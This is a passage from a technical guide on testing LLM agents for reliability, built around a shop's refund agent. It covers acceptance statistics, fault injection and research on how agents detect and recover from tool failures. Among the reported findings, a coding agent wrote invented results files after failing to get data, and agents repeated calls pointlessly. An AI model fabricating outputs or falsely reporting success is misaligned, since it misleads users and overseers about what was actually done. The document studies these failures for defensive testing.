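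The 200 requests need to be different. Running 40 requests five times each also gives 200 runs, but if the agent always passes or always fails a given request, repeating it adds no information about how the agent will handle new requests. In that extreme case, a 93% success rate gives an interval of roughly 78% to 98%. Repeated runs are still necessary for measuring pass^k, so the shop should plan for many scenarios and several runs of each.

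The same rule works for a limit on forbidden actions. With a limit of one in 1,000 and one-sided 95% bounds, the shop accepts the agent if 3,000 runs produce no forbidden actions, rejects it if they produce seven or more, and leaves the result undecided if they produce one to six. But the shop can also read the trajectory that led to a forbidden action. If the trajectory shows that the agent repeated a refund without checking the first one, the shop should fix the cause without waiting for enough forbidden actions to reject the agent.

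After the fix, the shop has to start again with a fresh batch, because the earlier runs tested the agent before it was changed. It should also count its attempts. An agent exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of a clean batch, but a 40% chance of at least one if the shop repeats the batch up to ten times.

### Keeping forbidden actions out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score and leave safety out. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have an excellent average. They therefore treat safety as a hard constraint, which good results elsewhere can't offset.

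Their separate safety score has a similar weakness. It is

$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E(\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}),$$

with severity on a scale from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one. The most accurate agent on Princeton's page has a safety score of 0.99 for the airline tasks, although it broke a rule in about one run in 50. The score multiplies that 2% by an average severity of 0.5 and subtracts the result from 1. A shop that saw only the 0.99 would not know whether the agent had made small slips or sent someone else's booking to a stranger.

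Suppose each correct refund saves the shop 5 dollars of staff time, and each payment to the wrong person costs it 400 dollars, as much as 80 correct refunds save. If an agent pays the wrong person in 1% of runs and is right in the rest, the shop gains an average of 95 cents per run. At 2%, the shop loses an average of 3.10 dollars per run, despite a success rate of 98%. Revealing a customer's address to someone else has no such dollar value, so no number of correct refunds can make up for it.

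The refund agent's release should therefore depend on separate conditions. The agent must reach the required success rate on ordinary requests and stay within a limit for each kind of forbidden action. The shop releases it only if the result for every condition is "accept", so a 99% success rate does not make up for an undecided result on double payments.

Different failures can have different limits. The shop might tolerate a receipt with the wrong date once in 100 runs and a double payment once in 1,000. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million runs, the shop would need about three million runs without one, so testing the agent is the wrong way to get assurance. It is easier to make the payment system refuse a second refund on the same order, because a programmer can check that rule with ordinary software tests and it holds whatever the model does.

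## How faults are injected

The kettle scenario depends on a lost reply from the payment system, so the shop has to make that failure happen on purpose. This is fault injection, in which engineers cause a failure at a chosen point and watch how the system responds. In a chaos experiment, a stricter version, they also state what normal behaviour is, predict what will happen, and run the system without the fault for comparison.

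### A chaos experiment, step by step

The method's best-known statement is *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, last revised in 2019. Engineers define a measurable sign of normal behaviour and predict that it will continue. They then introduce a realistic failure and look for a difference between the part of the system that suffered it and the part that did not. For the refund agent, the experiment might go like this:

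1. Define normal behaviour. Without faults, the agent makes exactly one correct refund in at least 95% of runs and never pays twice.
2. Predict the response. When the reply to a refund request gets lost, the agent will look up the order before it does anything else, and no run will end in a double payment. In its guidance for agents, AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, Amazon's cloud division recommends writing down which fallback should take over, how much worse the service may get, and how long recovery may take.
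3. Choose the fault. The payment system will carry out the first refund request, and the runtime will report a timeout. If the shop also slowed down the lookup tool, it would not know which fault had caused a failure.
4. Run with and without the fault. Both sets of runs use the same requests and initial records. The injector stays in place for the comparison runs but passes everything through unchanged, so that any side effect of the injector appears in both.
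5. Compare the ledgers and trajectories with the prediction.
6. Restore. The shop turns off the fault, resets the records, and checks that the agent behaves normally again.

Step 5 can overstate the damage a fault does. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the tasks that agents complete without a fault and measures the share they fail with it. If the refund agent handles 90 of 100 requests correctly without the fault, then fails 27 of those 90 with it, the loss is 30%. But an agent with a 90% chance of success on every request would fail about nine of the 90 on a second attempt even without the fault. The shop can measure this background loss by running the requests twice without the fault.

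Running times vary too. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) delayed one model call by a second in ChatDev, a team of programming agents. Runs took 48.1 seconds longer on average, and the median increase was 13.9 seconds. The researchers interpret this as the delay cascading through later steps, which is possible, but ordinary variation in how much the agents write could also account for some of it. The gap between the mean and the median suggests that a few very long runs raised the average.

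### Why testing starts outside the live service

*Principles of Chaos Engineering* strongly prefers experiments on live traffic, because systems behave differently depending on their environment and what users do. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) points out that this also saves engineers from building a realistic copy of the live system.

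AWS recommends running fault injection experiments outside the live service. This is the right place to start for an agent that moves money, because a double refund is harder to undo than a server shutdown. An agent that is not yet in use also has no live traffic to experiment on.

Mistakes in a simulated environment, such as a mock payment system that wrongly refuses second refunds, carry over into the experiment. A shop that wants to check its results after release could start with low-risk faults in the live service, such as a slow product catalogue.

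### Where a fault can enter

A fault can enter through the model's response, because the model usually runs on another company's servers. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a relay between the runtime and the model provider that can delay the start of a reply, stall it, drop the connection or report an overload. AgentChaos, a tool with 65 ready-made fault settings, also alters the provider's replies without changes to the agent's code. For the refund agent, the connection might break after the refund but before the model has written the email, so the customer would get her money without a receipt.

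The tool call is another natural place to inject faults. *AgentCheck* (2026) presents a program that sits between an agent and its tools and alters what the tools return. It offers twelve faults that affect tool execution, data quality or security. In the shop's case, the lookup tool could return a price of 400 dollars for the 40-dollar kettle. The test would show whether the agent notices that the customer has asked for much less.

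Some systems divide the work among several agents, so faults can also affect the messages between them. The shop might have one agent check the order and another make the payment. The injector could delay the message between them, send it twice, or delete its statement that order 4417 already has a refund.

The same fault can do much more damage at one point in a task than at another. Zhou and colleagues tested teams of agents on website-administration tasks and compared results on tasks that the teams had completed without a fault. When the injector removed a message carrying a tool result, teams with no second route for information still succeeded in 34.7–75.9% of cases, depending on the model and the team's structure. When it removed the final handover of evidence, they never succeeded. In the traces for one model, 82 of the 110 runs that lost a tool result later received another table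 of data, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. By the final handover, the agents had stopped calling tools, so they could not look for the data again.

Many agents keep notes between conversations, and these notes can be wrong. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds four kinds of faulty record to the memories of shopping, travel and customer-support agents: planted falsehoods, outdated facts, facts about the wrong user, and summaries that had drifted from the original. The refund agent might have a note that Maria Lopez prefers store credit, taken from a conversation with a different Maria Lopez. An agent can copy such a note into new ones, so to restore normal conditions the shop should replace the whole memory with a saved copy, not just delete the original note.

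An injector can also remove information the agent needs. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cuts early messages from the conversation history. If the message in which Maria identified herself is missing, the refund agent should ask her to identify herself again before paying.

Finally, the runtime can fail. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a fault that overrides a guardrail, an automatic check meant to block forbidden actions. The shop could make its runtime skip the staff approval for refunds above 100 dollars, then see whether anything else stops a 400-dollar refund.

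The tester could also shut down the runtime partway through a refund. Doing this at a named point, such as between making the payment and recording it, tests a particular claim about reliability. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a shutdown on a timer tests whatever the software happened to be doing at that moment.

### What goes wrong, for how long, and where

An injector needs three settings for each fault: what goes wrong, how long it lasts, and which calls it affects. For the kettle experiment, these would be "lose the reply", "once" and "the first refund request". Changing the last setting to "the first lookup" makes the fault nearly harmless, because the agent can safely repeat a lookup.

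How long a fault lasts determines what a good agent should do about it. Researchers commonly distinguish three kinds of persistence:

- A permanent fault affects every call until someone fixes the cause. If the refund tool's password has expired, trying again is useless, and the agent should hand Maria to a member of staff.
- A transient fault disappears by itself, such as a brief loss of connection during a lookup. One more attempt will probably work.
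- An intermittent fault comes and goes, like an overloaded order system that rejects requests in bursts. The agent may need to wait between attempts and eventually give up.

An experiment with only permanent faults reveals little about whether retries work. In *ChaosLLM* (2025), Iannillo tested three OpenAI models with tools that were unreachable, slow or unresponsive, or that returned wrong results, and every fault lasted for the whole run. Iannillo acknowledged that most incidents in live services are transient and made scheduling when faults start and stop a priority for later work.

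### Why the rate has to be per call

If a tester reports a fault rate of 20%, it matters whether that means 20% of tool calls or 20% of runs. When each call has an independent probability $\lambda$ of a fault, the probability of at least one fault in $n$ calls is

$$P(\text{at least one fault}) = 1 - (1-\lambda)^n.$$

If each call independently has a fault with probability $\lambda = 0.2$, about 74% of six-call runs will contain at least one fault ($1 - 0.8^6 \approx 0.74$). For only 20% of six-call runs to contain one, the rate would have to be about 3.7% per call.

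ReliabilityBench (Gupta) states fault rates per tool call, so runs with more calls are more likely to meet a fault. Its medium setting is 15–20%. In fault-free runs, agents averaged 2.1 tool calls on scheduling tasks and 5.4 on travel tasks. At 20% per call, roughly 37% of scheduling runs and 70% of travel runs would meet at least one fault. A lower success rate on travel tasks could therefore result from more frequent faults rather than worse handling of them.

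The number of calls depends on the agent as well as the task. A refund agent that looks up the order again before paying makes an extra call, which can also fail. Testers should therefore report how many faults each agent encountered alongside the rate they set. For an acceptance scenario, attaching the fault to a particular event is better than injecting faults at random. At a fault rate of 20% per call, four out of five first refund requests would go through normally and provide no evidence of how the agent handles a lost reply.

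### Repeating a schedule and checking that it worked

Random faults are useful for finding problems that nobody thought to write a scenario for. To make them repeatable, testers give the random-number generator a fixed starting number, called a seed. The same seed produces the same schedule of faults.

Comparisons between recovery methods are fairer when every method is tested with the same fault schedule, since otherwise one might do better simply because its faults were easier. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026) compared several ways of recovering from faults on 100 tasks, using the same tasks and fault schedules for each.

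However, a seed does not control what the agent does. Suppose the schedule puts a fault on the third tool call. Version A of the refund agent looks up the order, issues the refund and sends an email, so the fault hits the email. Version B looks up the order twice before issuing the refund, so the same fault hits the refund. Tying the fault to an event, such as the first refund request, keeps the comparison fair even if one version makes an extra lookup.

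Testers also need to check that the fault happened. In Iannillo's experiment, agents gave the right answer in 15 of the 45 runs with an unresponsive tool, but in all 15 the agent never called the broken tool, so those runs don't show that it can handle the fault. The tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill, were simple enough that the models could often solve them without the tool.

In their study of messages between agents, Zhou and colleagues scheduled 16,200 runs with faults. Of these, 318 ended before the point where the fault would occur, so they excluded those runs when measuring the faults' effects. Zhang and colleagues, who built a benchmark for diagnosing faults, compared each faulty run with a clean run on the same input. For example, if a fault should make an agent repeat itself, they checked for at least three identical calls.

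It is best for the injector to record each fault as it occurs, in a log the agent cannot see, because reconstructing the faults later is unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues removed the labels from their traces and asked DeepSeek-v4-pro to choose among ten types of fault, its first choice was correct only 24.8% of the time.

Checks can be broken without anyone noticing. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reports that 67 checks in one live agent system had been running empty commands for months. The system's developers now break rules on purpose to confirm that their checks detect the violations.

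### A worked case: MCP-Injector

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tried to base the faults they injected on problems people had reported. Their program, MCP-Injector, works with tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and outside software. It sits between the agent and the tool, so neither needs changes.

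The injector handles each tool call in four stages: observe, decide, act and record. If a refund agent asks for order 4417, the injector reads the tool's name and the order number. It then uses its settings, its seed and any fault already in progress to decide whether to interfere. If so, it might return an error itself, or get the real order and change the price. Finally, it logs what it did.

To decide how often to use each fault, the researchers collected discussions of problems and proposed changes from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tools. After filtering, they had 57,240 threads, which GPT-4o sorted by type of failure and persistence. Most did not describe a failure. The 13,824 that had a usable label for both became the fault mix:

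| Fault | What the injector does | Example for the refund agent | Share of mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | Returns an error message | The refund tool replies "access denied" | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output | Replaces about a third of the words | The order has the wrong buyer and price | 13.7% |
| Silent drop | Never replies | A lookup hangs | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | Returns the wrong type of data | A number arrives in place of an order record | 4.0% |
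| Delayed response | Waits 30 seconds | The order arrives late | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | Changes a character in about 8% of the words | Order 4417 becomes 4411 | 1.4% |

Each type of fault can be permanent, intermittent or transient, which makes 18 combinations. The injector selects each combination in proportion to how often it was reported. Permanent explicit errors appeared in 9,075 threads, so their probability is 9,075/13,824, or about 66%. Overall, an injected fault has a 91.3% chance of being permanent, an 8.0% chance of being intermittent and a 0.75% chance of being transient.

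The experiment used 25 tasks, each with a different set of tools, such as maps, unit conversion or scientific computing. Two of OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, did every task in three runtimes with three seeds. Each combination ran once without the injector, once with the injector passing everything through, and once with faults, for a total of 1,350 runs. Each completed run's score was the median of five grades from GPT-4o mini.

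The injector had no clear effect on scores when it passed everything through. When it injected faults, the average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, a drop of 60%. Yet agents still finished 93.3% of the runs, compared with 98.0% in the pass-through runs, so a developer who checked only whether the agent finished would have missed most of the drop in scores.

According to the log, no fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs with the fault mix. In 29 of them the agent called no tools, and in the other 26 the injector had selected an intermittent fault that was never triggered. Excluding all 55 runs increases the drop in the score from 60% to 67%.

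Only 9 of the 1,905 faults in the log were intermittent or transient, so the experiment also hardly tested temporary faults. The researchers had used one model of fault timing to calculate how often intermittent faults should occur, but the injector used the numbers differently. As a result, an intermittent explicit error had only about a 2% chance of affecting any given call. Half the runs had at most two tool calls in which such an error could occur.

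### What the fall in score measures

MCP-Injector applied each fault to all of a task's tools, and permanent faults lasted until the end of the run. The most likely fault, a permanent explicit error, therefore left the agent with no working tool. In many of these runs, no agent could have completed the task as intended, so poor fault handling does not explain the whole drop.

The grading made this worse. One agent that could not search a map said so, offered to try another approach, and scored zero. Another converted units from memory without calling a tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. The shop would want the opposite scoring. If the payment system is down, the refund agent should tell Maria that it can't pay her yet and hand her over to a member of staff, and the scenario should count that as a pass.

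This also weakens the researchers' conclusion that a larger model does not improve fault tolerance. The larger model kept about the same share of its fault-free score as the smaller one (p = 0.96 for the difference), and it completed fewer of the faulty runs, 91.1% compared with 95.6%. But about half of the gap in completion rates was already there without faults, and the confidence interval for the difference in retained score, −0.39 to 0.37, is wide enough to allow a considerable advantage for either model. A better model also has little opportunity to show its skill when every tool is broken.

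The results suggest differences between runtimes. Agents in LangChain lost about 0.9 points less than those in the benchmark's own runtime (p = 0.048), and about 0.8 points less than those in OpenAI's Agents SDK (p = 0.074). But agents in the benchmark's runtime also made many more tool calls and so met more faults, an average of 8.6 per run compared with 2.3 in LangChain, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the runtime's error handling from the effect of meeting more faults.

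Iannillo and colleagues describe their mix of faults as a stress test. It contains too many permanent faults to represent ordinary use, because people are more likely to report a fault that happens every time than one that disappears before they can investigate. The two models also come from a single family and are far less capable than the leading models of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of how those models would cope. The judge is a language model too, and the researchers acknowledge that it sometimes rewards answers that the tools don't support.

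The shop can reuse the method, but its own records of failed calls would be a better guide than the mix to how often each fault occurs and how long it lasts. It would also have to add the fault that causes the double payment. A call that MCP-Injector silently drops never reaches the tool, and Gupta's injector returns a timeout without running the tool. An agent that repeats its refund request after either fault would therefore pay Maria once and pass the test. To catch the double payment, the injector has to forward the refund request, let the payment go through, and then discard the reply.

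## How agents respond to faults

When a tool fails, the refund agent has to notice the failure, change its plan if necessary, and still get Maria her 40 dollars without sending the same request over and over. An agent can be good at one of these and bad at another. If the shop knows only that a run failed, it can't tell whether the agent missed the error or saw it and responded badly.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured these stages separately in 1,920 runs. Six models worked through 24 simulated tasks, such as booking travel, trading shares and managing files. In four fifths of the runs, an injector was set to cause one fault:

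- Timeout: the call returns a timeout error.
- Missing tool: the tool disappears, and an error says it is unavailable.
- Renamed input: the tool rejects the call, as if one of its inputs had a new name.
- Corrupted value: the call succeeds but returns something wrong in the right format, such as a number that is off by 20–60% or a list with an item missing.

The timeout, the missing tool and the renamed input are explicit faults, which return an error the agent can read. The corrupted value is a silent fault, because nothing in the reply's format shows that the value is wrong. Kraishan excluded 226 runs in which the fault never occurred, mostly because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

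### Noticing

A language model read each tool result and what the agent wrote next, then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The model was not told which runs contained a fault. By this measure, agents noticed 91.3% of explicit faults and 58.8% of corrupted values. The rates for the three explicit faults were within half a percentage point of each other, although each fault requires a different response. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to error messages rather than to the content a tool returns.

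Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free runs where the call had in fact succeeded. Some of the 58.8% would therefore have complained about a correct value too. If false alarms are equally common in both groups, the share of runs in which the corruption itself made the difference is

$$\frac{0.588 - 0.268}{1 - 0.268} \approx 0.44.$$

The same correction gives 0.88 for explicit faults, so the gap between the two is wider than it first appears.

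The figure for corrupted values is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 45.7% to 71.2%, probably because some wrong values are much easier to spot than others. An agent can tell that a fuel level above the tank's capacity is wrong. But if the lookup tool returns a price of 52 dollars for Maria's kettle and she hasn't mentioned what she paid, the agent has no reason to doubt it. The grading is also imperfect, matching a person's verdict in 85.9% of the 92 runs compared. An agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it was counted as not noticing.

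*AgentCheck* found the same pattern, although it measured whether the agent passed rather than what it noticed. Five agent configurations passed 184 of 200 runs in which a tool failed to execute properly, but only 95 of 200 in which the tool returned bad data. The best configuration, running on DeepSeek, passed 29 of its 40 bad-data runs, and the worst, running on Llama, passed 13.

Telling the agent to check its results did not help in Kraishan's test of two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5. Kraishan added a line to the prompt asking for a brief check after every tool call, and the share of corrupted values the agents noticed went from 60.6% to 59.6%. The test covered one sentence and one model family, so a better instruction might work. Kraishan points out that a short warning did help in an earlier experiment by Sun and colleagues, but there the models judged a single output on request and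 didn't have to keep a longer task going.

Checking the values in code is probably more reliable. For example, before passing a price to the refund agent, the runtime could compare it with the amount on the original payment.

Faults can also affect the model's own replies. AgentChaos tested this in five agent systems with four models by replacing replies with errors, emptying them, or cutting them to 30% of their length. Cutting replies short reduced success more than any other fault type tested. Agent systems usually detect a server error and try again, but they may accept a shortened reply as complete. For example, if the refund agent's model summarises the policy as "refund up to 100 dollars, unless the order already has a refund", and the reply breaks off after "dollars", the agent continues with a rule that permits a double payment.

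Truncation is also hard to diagnose afterwards. According to the AgentChaos developers, existing diagnostic methods identified it correctly only 4.3% of the time, compared with up to about 53% across all fault types. They say that agent developers tend to blame the model's ability instead. A team that makes this mistake may pay for a better model when it only needed its runtime to check whether each reply was complete. This check is easy when a reply has reached a length limit, because model providers normally send a code with each reply that gives the reason it ended.

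Missing information causes similar trouble in teams of agents. Zhou and colleagues examined 8,335 failed runs for signs that anything had rejected the faulty message or stopped the work. They found no such sign in 20.7% of all the failures, and none in 76.2% of those where a message arrived with part of its content missing. But when the final handover of evidence was lost or late, every failure was visible immediately.

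In one example, a checking agent accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the task also required the evidence. The 76.2% figure therefore depends partly on this strict definition of success.

### Changing the plan

Kraishan recorded a change of plan whenever the agent's next action differed from the one that had failed. A higher rate of plan changes isn't always better, because repeating the same lookup is often the right response to a timeout.

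Kraishan compared models that reason at length before answering with models that don't, using one of each from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families and 450 matched pairs of runs. The reasoning models detected faults less often, by 9.3 percentage points, and changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, but the interval ran from 9.3 points lower to 4.5 points higher, so there was no clear difference in recovery.

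These results are weak evidence that a reasoning model will handle faults worse, and they give the shop no reason to assume it will handle them better. The evidence is weak because it comes from only three pairs of models, and the largest differences came from Qwen. DeepSeek's reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. A reasoning model might also note a problem in its private reasoning but not in its message. Rabanser and colleagues found reasoning models generally more reliable, but their measure covers much more than faults.

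How the runtime presents an error also affects what the agent does next. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open-weight models by keeping the error the same and changing where it appeared in the conversation. When a temporary error arrived as the result of the failed tool call, as errors normally do, five of the six models in their main first experiment repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. In another version, the runtime deleted the failed call from the conversation and described the error in a note attached to the user's request. The same five models then almost always responded correctly to errors they could fix.

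Deleting the failed call also made Llama-3.1-8B keep calling tools after errors that no retry could fix, such as denied access. It did not stop in any of 60 cases, even when the note included "Do not call any tool again". When the runtime kept the failed call and put the note in a new user message after it, the model stopped in 59 of 60. The larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly in 95% of cases with the ordinary presentation, 2% when the runtime deleted the failed call, and 100% when it kept the call and added the note in a new message.

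In most of these comparisons, the note included advice for the model, such as that a retry should succeed. The results therefore show how well models follow advice in different places more than how well they diagnose faults themselves. Even so, a change in how the runtime reports errors could alter the agent's behaviour even with the same model, so teams should repeat their fault tests after making one.

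### Recovering

Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it left the simulated systems in exactly the same state as a fault-free run of the same task by the same model. After a single timeout, 59.6% of runs met this standard. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so most of the mismatches after a timeout came from ordinary variation between runs.

| Condition | Agent reported a problem | Ended in the same state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
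|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Renamed input | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Corrupted value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |

Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. Fault-free runs differ from one another, so a fault that spoiled one run in 20 would be hard to detect. Matching the final state of a fault-free run also doesn't prove that the agent was right, because both runs could contain the same mistake. Checking each run against a required final state, as in the kettle scenario, avoids both problems.

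The result for corrupted values is less reassuring than it looks because, as Kraishan notes, a wrong value that the agent only reads can change what it tells the user without changing any records. The refund agent, however, pays the amount it reads, so a corrupted price would also make the ledger wrong.

The table also shows that noticing a fault isn't enough to recover from it. Agents noticed a missing tool as often as a timeout but recovered from it much less often. Across all faults, the recovery rate was 55.6% when the agent noticed and 55.7% when it didn't. These overall rates may understate the benefit of noticing, because corrupted values were the hardest faults to notice and among the least likely to change the final state. Among runs with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 50% higher when the agent noticed. After Kraishan also accounted for differences between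 models, the odds were 29% higher, a difference that could have been due to chance.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an even weaker link between detection and repair in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The agents detected an error in a third of the runs but never corrected it. The sample leaves out successful runs, and a run in which an agent noticed and repaired an error would probably have succeeded. The result therefore shows that agents can detect an error without correcting it, but it cannot be used to estimate how often detection leads to a repair.

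Gupta argues that simpler agents recover better from faults. ReAct, the simpler of the two designs he compares, alternates between reasoning and tool calls. Reflexion also has the agent reflect on its failures and revise its approach. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67.3%).

These samples are too small to show which design is better. If the two designs were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in eight. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 3 points in Reflexion's favour to 31 points in ReAct's. This interval is probably too narrow, because the faults came from repeated runs of only 20 tasks and so weren't independent. If the true rates are close to the observed ones, an experiment would need roughly 160 independent faults per design to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

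Gupta's other evidence for ReAct, the simpler design, is no stronger. In each set of 80 runs with Gemini 2.0 Flash, ReAct passed one more than Reflexion on tasks in their original wording and three more on the most heavily reworded tasks. His finding that rate limits (temporary refusals because of too many requests) do the most harm also depends on a few runs. Agents passed 75 of 80 runs with rate limits, 78 with incomplete data and 79 with timeouts.

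Pipelines, in which each agent passes its work to the next, seem fragile when faults occur, but how the other systems tested ranked in robustness depended on the model. AgentChaos claims that architecture determines robustness and the model doesn't, because four systems ranked in the same order with each of four models. Its own figures contradict this. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, MapCoder, a pipeline, did lose the most with every model, between 46 and 50 percentage points. But EvoMAC, whose agents revise their work repeatedly, lost the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with each of the other three models.

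Zhou and colleagues compared models and structures more directly, using the same faults. Switching to another model rescued between 0.2% and 4.5% of failed runs, while switching to a structure with a second route for information rescued between 19.3% and 27.0%. Part of this advantage comes from the experiment's design, because the second route carried a copy of the evidence made before the fault. When the fault affected every route, none of the 18 runs succeeded. A second route also did little about silent failures, which made up 51.6% of the failures that remained.

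Presenting errors better can also help agents finish whole tasks. Woo and colleagues built a program that recognises an error, keeps the failed call in the conversation and adds advice in a new message. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool-use tasks with deliberate faults, the program raised success on explicit faults by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion.

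The program made no measurable difference on Kraishan's 24 tasks. Woo and colleagues suggest that correcting one step may not change the outcome of a long task. Another possible reason is that most explicit faults did little damage in those tasks, leaving little to repair.

The program had to guess the type of error from its wording, and gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. When the researchers gave models advice based on the exact type of fault, success was another 17 to 19 points higher. The shop's developers know what their payment system's error codes mean, so they can probably write better advice than a general-purpose program can.

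### Repeating

In Kraishan's experiment, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row after 12.5% to 22.2% of faults, depending on the type of fault. They repeated a call with identical inputs that many times in less than 2% of runs, so they were rarely stuck in a simple loop. Some of the other repeated calls may have been useful work, such as three separate purchases. Kraishan gives no rate for fault-free runs, so it is unclear how much of the repetition the faults caused.

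Woo and colleagues saw more obviously pointless repetition when they ran a coding agent on six tasks that needed data from an online service. The service refused access, so the right response was to tell the user. Without the added advice, the agent made an average of 7.7 requests with Qwen3-8B and 3.8 with Qwen3-32B. It also wrote a results file in two of six runs with the smaller model and three of six with the larger, although it had no data and must have invented the contents. With the advice, it made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs.

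Six tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the invented files show why tests should check what an agent does after it runs out of useful options. A refund agent that tries a broken payment tool eight times wastes a minute, but if it then tells Maria that her money is on the way, she may wait for days.

For temporary errors, the program's advice to the agent is that repeating the call should succeed. In the kettle scenario, an agent that follows this advice will pay Maria twice. Woo and colleagues tested only read-only tools and benchmark tools, and they say such advice should be limited to calls that are safe to repeat.

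### Why two studies of faults seem to disagree

Rabanser and colleagues also injected faults in their Princeton study, and found that most models coped almost perfectly. They measured fault robustness as

$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right),$$

where $\text{Acc}_0$ is the agent's success rate without faults and $\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}$ its success rate with them. An agent that drops from 80% to 76% scores 0.95. Most models were close to the maximum of 1. Iannillo and colleagues, using MCP-Injector, found that faults reduced agents' average score by 60%, which would be 0.40 on the same scale.

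The experiments differed in several ways:

| | Princeton | MCP-Injector |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Airline customer service and general research questions | 25 tasks with a variety of tools |
| Models | 15 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Two open-weight models from OpenAI |
| Faults | API, authentication and tool-calling faults, with a probability of 20% | Mostly error messages, and 91.3% of the mix permanent |
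| Measure | Share of tasks completed correctly | A language model's grade out of 10 |

How long the faults lasted is the best-supported explanation. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of failing, three attempts in a row will all fail less than 1% of the time, so an agent that retries will do well, but retrying can't get past a permanent fault. About 66% of the faults in the MCP-Injector mix were permanent error messages, which left the agent without a working tool. If agents scored zero in those runs and scored as usual in the others, the average would fall by about 66%, which is more than the fall Iannillo and colleagues observed.

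Other experiments have tested the effect of persistence within a single study. In AgentChaos, faults in every model reply did more damage than single, occasional or short-lived ones, reducing success by up to 62 points. Kraishan's results for missing tools and timeouts also support this, because agents noticed both equally often but recovered much less often from missing tools. Persistence may also explain the gap between the Princeton and MCP-Injector results, but this is still conjecture because neither group ran enough tests of the same agents with both temporary and permanent faults.

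The visibility of the faults probably explains less. Kraishan and *AgentCheck* provide good evidence that agents handle silent faults worse than explicit ones, but most of the faults in the MCP-Injector mix were error messages, which agents usually notice.

Differences between the models may contribute, but nobody has tested this by running both groups of models on the same faults. The experiments by Woo and colleagues make this explanation plausible, because some small open-weight models rarely retried after a temporary error. But the Princeton study included models as old as Claude 3 Haiku, from early 2024, which is presumably weaker than the larger of the two MCP-Injector models. If weak models were the main cause, low scores should have been more common in the Princeton study too.

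The same agents can look robust or fragile depending on what researchers measure. With MCP-Injector's faults, agents kept 95% of their completion rate but only 40% of their average grade. Completion here means only finishing a run, which is a much lower standard than completing the task correctly, so these results don't show how the agents would have scored on the Princeton measure.

The measures also differ in how they treat an agent that cannot complete its task. ToolMaze passes an agent that stops when a fault is permanent, whereas the MCP-Injector experiment scored an agent zero when it admitted it could not search a map.

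Rabanser and colleagues caution that their changes to agents' working conditions cover only some of what happens in practice, and they call for better benchmarks. The near-perfect scores they report are reasonable evidence that many agents can handle occasional faults in the kinds of task tested, but don't show what the shop's agent will do when the payment system is down all afternoon.

The shop can test how the agent responds to faults by running the same refund requests with no fault, with a temporary fault and with a permanent one. In the temporary fault, the refund tool rejects the agent's first attempt without paying, and the agent should still make exactly one payment. In the permanent fault, the tool rejects every attempt, and the agent should make no payment and tell Maria that the refund failed.

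## Actions interrupted before they are confirmed

When the refund tool rejects a request, the agent can tell that no money has moved. After a timeout, it can't tell whether the refund went through and the reply was lost, or the request never arrived. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes this as a split between the response channel, which carries the tool's reply, and the effect channel, through which the action changes the world. Emails, orders and software releases have the same problem.

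### Retrying, assuming success and stopping

After the timeout, the first request may have failed for good, may still be in progress, or may have gone through. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, scored models' recovery choices against all three possibilities. For Maria's refund, with a payment system that accepts repeated requests, the outcomes are:

| First request | Agent retries | Agent assumes success | Agent stops and hands over |
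|---|---|---|---|
| Failed for good | One refund | No refund, but Maria hears that she has one | No refund until staff act |
| Still in progress | Two refunds | One refund | One refund, unconfirmed |
| Went through | Two refunds | One refund | One refund, unconfirmed |

Stopping is the safest choice, but someone still has to find out whether the refund went through. If a staff member issues it again without checking, Maria may still get 80 dollars.

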